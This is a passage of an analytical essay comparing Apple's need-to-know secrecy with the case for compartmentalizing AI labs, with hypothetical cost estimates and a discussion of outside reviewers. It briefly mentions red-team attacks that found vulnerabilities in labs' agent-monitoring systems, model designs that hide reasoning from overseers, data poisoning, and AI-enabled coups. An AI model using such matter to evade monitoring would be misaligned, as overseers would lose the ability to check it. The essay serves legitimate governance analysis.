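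That reply is correct, but Apple is so profitable that it would barely notice if secrecy delayed a product by a month or led two groups to hire for the same job. A month's delay may well matter to an AI developer with several competitors of similar strength.

### Siri's delay as evidence

Apple's AI staff had some trouble learning about one another's work. Unnamed sources complained about it in 2015, and Apple's 2024 demonstration reportedly surprised members of the Siri team. But the two groups that built competing models knew about each other and quarrelled openly. Few people would dispute that Apple fell behind, since the new Siri came out about 17 months late.

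The weakest part of the argument is the claim that secrecy rules caused the delay. Former staff mostly blamed feuds, changes of direction and privacy limits, and Apple was also short of chips. Staff may not notice how secrecy hinders them, so it may have contributed to the delay, but that possibility isn't a reason to think it was a main cause.

AI developers provide a more direct test. OpenAI developed o1 while it was introducing its tents, and Anthropic has restricted knowledge of its compute multipliers since 2023. Both are still among the leading developers. Someone who accepts the argument from Siri could answer that both might be further ahead with no restrictions, which nobody can check. They could also answer, correctly, that both companies left much of their other work open. The two companies' record therefore shows that an AI developer can stay among the leaders with partial secrecy,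 but it is little evidence of how one would do if it sealed off every team.

### Where AI developers differ from Apple

Apple's rules mostly protect secrets that expire when a product launches, but model weights still need protection after a model is released. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report that extends RAND's earlier work on weights, points out that a thief who has the weights can run and adapt the model at once, without doing any research. The model will look dated in a year or two, but it will still be able to help someone break into a hospital's computers if it could when it was new.

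Some methods lose their value within weeks and others over years. The RAND researchers cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor that steals one method equivalent to 20 percent more computing power saves about two months of average progress. If it steals ten such methods and their effects compound, it saves about 21 months.

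The real gain may be smaller. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, notes that models with published weights aren't far behind closed ones, despite being built with less computing power and worse data. It concludes that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce". If so, a thief would already know several of the ten methods.

Methods are also easier to leak than hardware designs. An engineer who wants to give a competitor Apple's circuit-board test procedures needs the files, and download logs helped to expose several of the thefts Apple has reported. A training method may be a single equation, and experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important methods could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Those leaks leave no download to detect, so limiting how many people know a method is one of the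 few protections left. But a complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code, and a researcher who remembers the idea may need months to rebuild it.

Apple can tolerate closed groups partly because it combines their work on a yearly schedule. A battery team and a display team can agree on dimensions and work apart for months, while people above them fit the results into an autumn product. AI researchers, by contrast, reuse one another's results all the time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that confining people to one compartment is particularly hard in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Apple's engineers also complained that their work was combined too late, so the difference is one of degree.

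Apple also has far more staff than any one secret project needs, and almost all of them could do their jobs without knowing about its car project. At an AI developer, a large share of the technical staff may work on the same line of models. When Anthropic had 150 employees, a secret known to 60 of them would have been kept from only 90. This difference from Apple shrinks as AI developers grow, but the number of people who know a secret method tends to grow too, because the engineers who run the computers often need to know it.

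Finally, Apple and AI developers differ in who wants their secrets. RAND's researchers describe five levels of protection, each designed for more capable attackers than the last. Apple's system looks a lot like the third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and dishonest insiders. That level includes a list of authorized people for each compartment, code names, special training, and software that enforces access, all of which Apple uses in some form. But the third level also bars staff from using their own devices for AI research, whereas Apple has encouraged employees to keep work files in personal iCloud accounts.

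The fourth level, meant to protect against leading state intelligence services, adds encryption between compartments, strict travel policies, and a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the company. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site. Nobody has reported that Apple adopted such rules, so its history can't show how they would affect a research company.

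These differences probably make compartments both more useful and more disruptive for an AI developer than for Apple. Stolen weights and methods stay valuable for longer, and someone leaving with a method in their head is harder to detect. But AI researchers need each other's results more often, and the company can leave out fewer people.

### A worked example

No AI developer has published the figures that would show which effect is larger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets and how much secure rooms for classified work slow government projects. A hypothetical example can at least show which figures matter.

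Suppose a developer has 2,000 researchers, all of whom can read about every secret method. Limiting each method to 60 people would cut the number who could leak it by 97 percent. In the earlier theft example, each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking everything he could reach. At those odds, the chance that a particular method gets out would fall from about 86 percent to about 6 percent.

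Those figures overstate the benefit of compartments, because a competitor will go after the people who understand a method best. If the 60 experts are ten times as likely to leak as everyone else, compartments reduce the chance of a leak only from about 92 percent to about 45 percent. The count of pairs also doesn't show how many methods each person knows, and somebody has to combine the methods in a training run. If the same 30 people know all ten methods, and each method has 30 other people who know it, the total is still 600, but any one of the people who know all ten could leak them all.

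To estimate the research time lost to clearance, suppose that a company has 2,000 researchers and each asks for a colleague's results once a week. Suppose also that one request in five needs clearance, which takes three working days, so each researcher waits an average of 0.6 days a week. If researchers can do nothing useful while they wait, the company loses 12 percent of its research time, equivalent to the work of 240 researchers. If they can fill two thirds of the wait with other work, it loses 4 percent, equivalent to the work of 80.

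| Assumption changed | Time lost if the wait is idle | Time lost if two thirds of it is used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 4% |
| One request a month instead of one a week | 3% | 1% |
| One request a day | 60% | 20% |
| Clearance in half a day | 2% | 0.7% |
| One request a day, clearance in half a day | 10% | 3.3% |
| 5% of requests need clearance | 3% | 1% |

The time lost is the number of requests multiplied by the share that need clearance, the length of the wait and the fraction of the wait that is wasted. Of these, the number of requests probably differs most between Apple and an AI developer. An Apple engineer who needs something from a closed group once a month loses at most 3 percent of their time. A researcher who needs something every day could lose 60 percent, although some waits would overlap and most people would find a way around the rules long before losing that much.

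The waiting time is the easiest figure to change. The original assumptions produce 400 clearance requests a week. At half an hour each, five full-time administrators could handle them, which would cost much less than losing 80 researchers.

But quick approval can spread methods too widely. If the administrators approved all 400 requests each week, and each approval taught one new person a method, everyone would know every method in less than a year. The number of holders can stay near 60 only if the company refuses most requests or answers them without revealing the method. The company could let access to files expire, but a researcher who had learned a method would still know it. In a company that keeps to 60 holders, refusals therefore hinder researchers more than waiting does.

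The formula also leaves out questions that researchers never ask because they don't know an answer exists, and a fast clearance desk doesn't help with those. If one researcher in three loses three weeks a year to a fault that another team already understands, the average loss is one week per researcher, or about 2 percent of the working year.

Whether secrecy is worth the lost time depends on how valuable the secrets are. If research slows in proportion to the lost time, a 12 percent loss turns a year's work into 13.6 months and a 4 percent loss turns it into 12.5. At 12 percent, the delays would take about 13 years to add up to the 21 months that a competitor could save by stealing all ten methods. That favours secrecy if a competitor has the chips and staff to use the methods and couldn't soon find them itself. If Redwood is right that AI developers have few valuable secrets, even a 4 percent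 loss may be too much.

The 20 experts RAND consulted split in a similar way. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense for a particular company, but generally neither side denied that security was needed or that the strictest measures were expensive.

### Who learns about a risky project

If Apple's secrecy hides a mistake in an unreleased watch, the watch usually ends up late or worse. At an AI developer, a need-to-know rule might keep safety staff from ever hearing about a system they should examine before anyone uses it. The danger can begin well before release. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), AI companies already use new models internally, sometimes long before the public gets them.

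AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 post by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the fullest version of this worry. He thought there was a good chance that a company would train AGI before the end of the decade, and he defined AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that, by default, only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams inside a silo would know at first. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

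Kokotajlo compared this with the Manhattan Project, which kept its work on the first atomic bombs secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Secrecy can therefore exclude the people who are supposed to supervise a project and still fail to stop spies. He proposed that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to any model in internal use, publish their reasons for thinking it safe, and let employees criticize those reasons in public.

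Much of this depends on a forecast, and his numbers are guesses. He also admitted that his proposals would let bad actors learn some things sooner, but he thought company leaders were likely to exaggerate this drawback, because a capable foreign government would probably know already. The narrower point applies with or without AGI. When fewer people know about a system, fewer can notice that something is wrong with it.

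A safety team can also be cut off from projects inside its own company. An online comment, *Some reasons why the "ten people on the inside" might have massive trouble*, reports secondhand that some siloing of this kind already happens. If the safety team can't look at a risky project itself, it has to ask someone on that project's team to check it. Those people understand the project best, but they may not want to find a reason to delay it.

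Boards depend heavily on what executives tell them, so a warning from an employee can matter a great deal. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about the danger that China could infiltrate the company, and later showed it to some board members. Reuters reported this in the same investigation as the employees' warnings about OpenAI's shared code. Employees can write such memos only about things they are allowed to know, so very few people on a closed project could write one.

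OpenAI's dispute over hidden reasoning shows how hard it can be to separate a safety question from a trade secret. The designs that Balesni opposed would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. This makes them both commercially valuable and worrying to safety researchers, so a rule that keeps the designs secret also conceals the safety problem.

The same difficulty came up when OpenAI let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to Hindustan Times, Korbak warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access, while the head of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR's inquiry was limited. But Balesni said that OpenAI had authorized him to discuss his proposal against the new designs with an outside researcher once he had removed the company's secrets from it, so some safety arguments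 can apparently be made without confidential details.

At Apple, only people at the top see the whole company's work. The same arrangement might be dangerous at an AI developer, though it isn't generally considered dangerous at Apple. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* discusses how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It recommends security that protects against senior executives too, and sharing powerful capabilities with several independent parties. A need-to-know rule that exempts the chief executive meets neither recommendation.

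Compartments can also make AI safer. Developers filter training data partly to remove material planted by someone who wants to corrupt the model. *AI Integrity* (2026) suggests giving different stages of the filtering to different teams, so that no insider learns how to get past all of them. It adds that the separation would reduce productivity and might make the filters worse.

### Clearing the reviewers

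A company can keep its projects compartmentalized and still allow oversight by giving its critics access. Need-to-know rules can include the people who check a project, just as bank secrecy rules allow for auditors. Anthropic, for example, has such an arrangement with six employees of the nonprofit METR. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a single chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

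Even so, six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. But small teams have found problems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks, with similar results. A few people can test one system thoroughly, but overseeing a whole company is a different task.

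Reviewers may also see too little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their results less rigorous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditing a single component can mislead people about a company's overall risk, and recommends that auditors also examine its computing hardware and decision-making. A reviewer cleared for one compartment has much the same problem as an Apple engineer cleared for one part of a phone. Anthropic's exclusion of model architectures would matter a lot if the risk lay in the architecture, as OpenAI's critics feared it did with hidden reasoning.

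The companies answer that each reviewer is another person who could leak. This is a fair concern. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key to public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Technology may eventually reduce the problem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that would let outsiders test a model without seeing the company's secrets or showing the company their tests.

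In the worked example, clearing ten reviewers to see all ten methods adds only 100 pairs of a person and a secret to the 600 in the strictest version, so the total is still 96.5 percent below the open company's. The reviewers also need to know which projects exist, because nobody can ask to inspect a project she has never heard of. Regulators already face this difficulty. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the problem circular, because regulators can't find out what internal systems exist without information that only oversight would compel companies to provide.

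### Restricting less than everything

A developer has options between Google's old codebase and Apple's lockdown rooms. It could restrict only the weights, restrict the weights and a few important methods, or clear whole teams for related methods and add named reviewers. The table uses the earlier assumptions of one request a week and a three-day wait, with invented figures for how many requests would need clearance under each design. The lower figure for lost time assumes that researchers use two thirds of the wait productively.

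| Design | Requests needing clearance | Person-secret pairs for methods | Research time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 1% | 20,000 | 0.2–0.6% |
| Weights and two of the ten methods, 60 holders each | 4% | 16,120 | 0.8–2.4% |
| Weights, with teams of 400 each cleared for two methods, plus ten reviewers | 5% | 4,100 | 1–3% |
| Weights and all ten methods, 60 holders each | 20% | 600 | 4–12% |

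Restricting only the weights imposes little burden and protects what a thief could use immediately. It also lets safety staff and critics keep reading about every project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at their fourth level and its methods only at the second. But any of the 2,000 researchers could still take all ten methods to a competitor.

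Restricting two methods removes only 19 percent of the pairs in the table, but it may still be worthwhile if those two are worth much more than the rest. Suppose each of them is equivalent to 60 percent more computing power, and each of the other eight to 5 percent. The two would then account for about 70 percent of the combined gain. However, it is difficult to pick them in advance. A company may recognize its best method only after hundreds of people have used it, and by then a restriction mostly keeps out new staff. Colleagues will also ask about the best methods more than the others, so restricting them would hinder work more than the table suggests.

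Giving clearance to whole teams removes about 80 percent of the pairs and loses a quarter as much time as the strictest design. Researchers can talk freely to the 400 people they are most likely to need, much as Kocienda's group did behind its locked doors. The estimate of lost time assumes that three quarters of the requests that would otherwise need clearance stay within a team. If only half do, the loss doubles to between 2 and 6 percent. A competitor that recruits one person learns two methods instead of ten, unless that person runs the large training jobs and knows all ten.

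Of the three designs, this one also most needs reviewers, because it hides whole projects from most of the company's safety staff. The ten reviewers account for only 100 of its 4,100 pairs. They could be the company's own safety staff, outsiders such as METR's, or a mixture, and somebody other than the leaders of the projects they review should choose them. Reuters reported that experts already doubt the independence of the current evaluators, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews.
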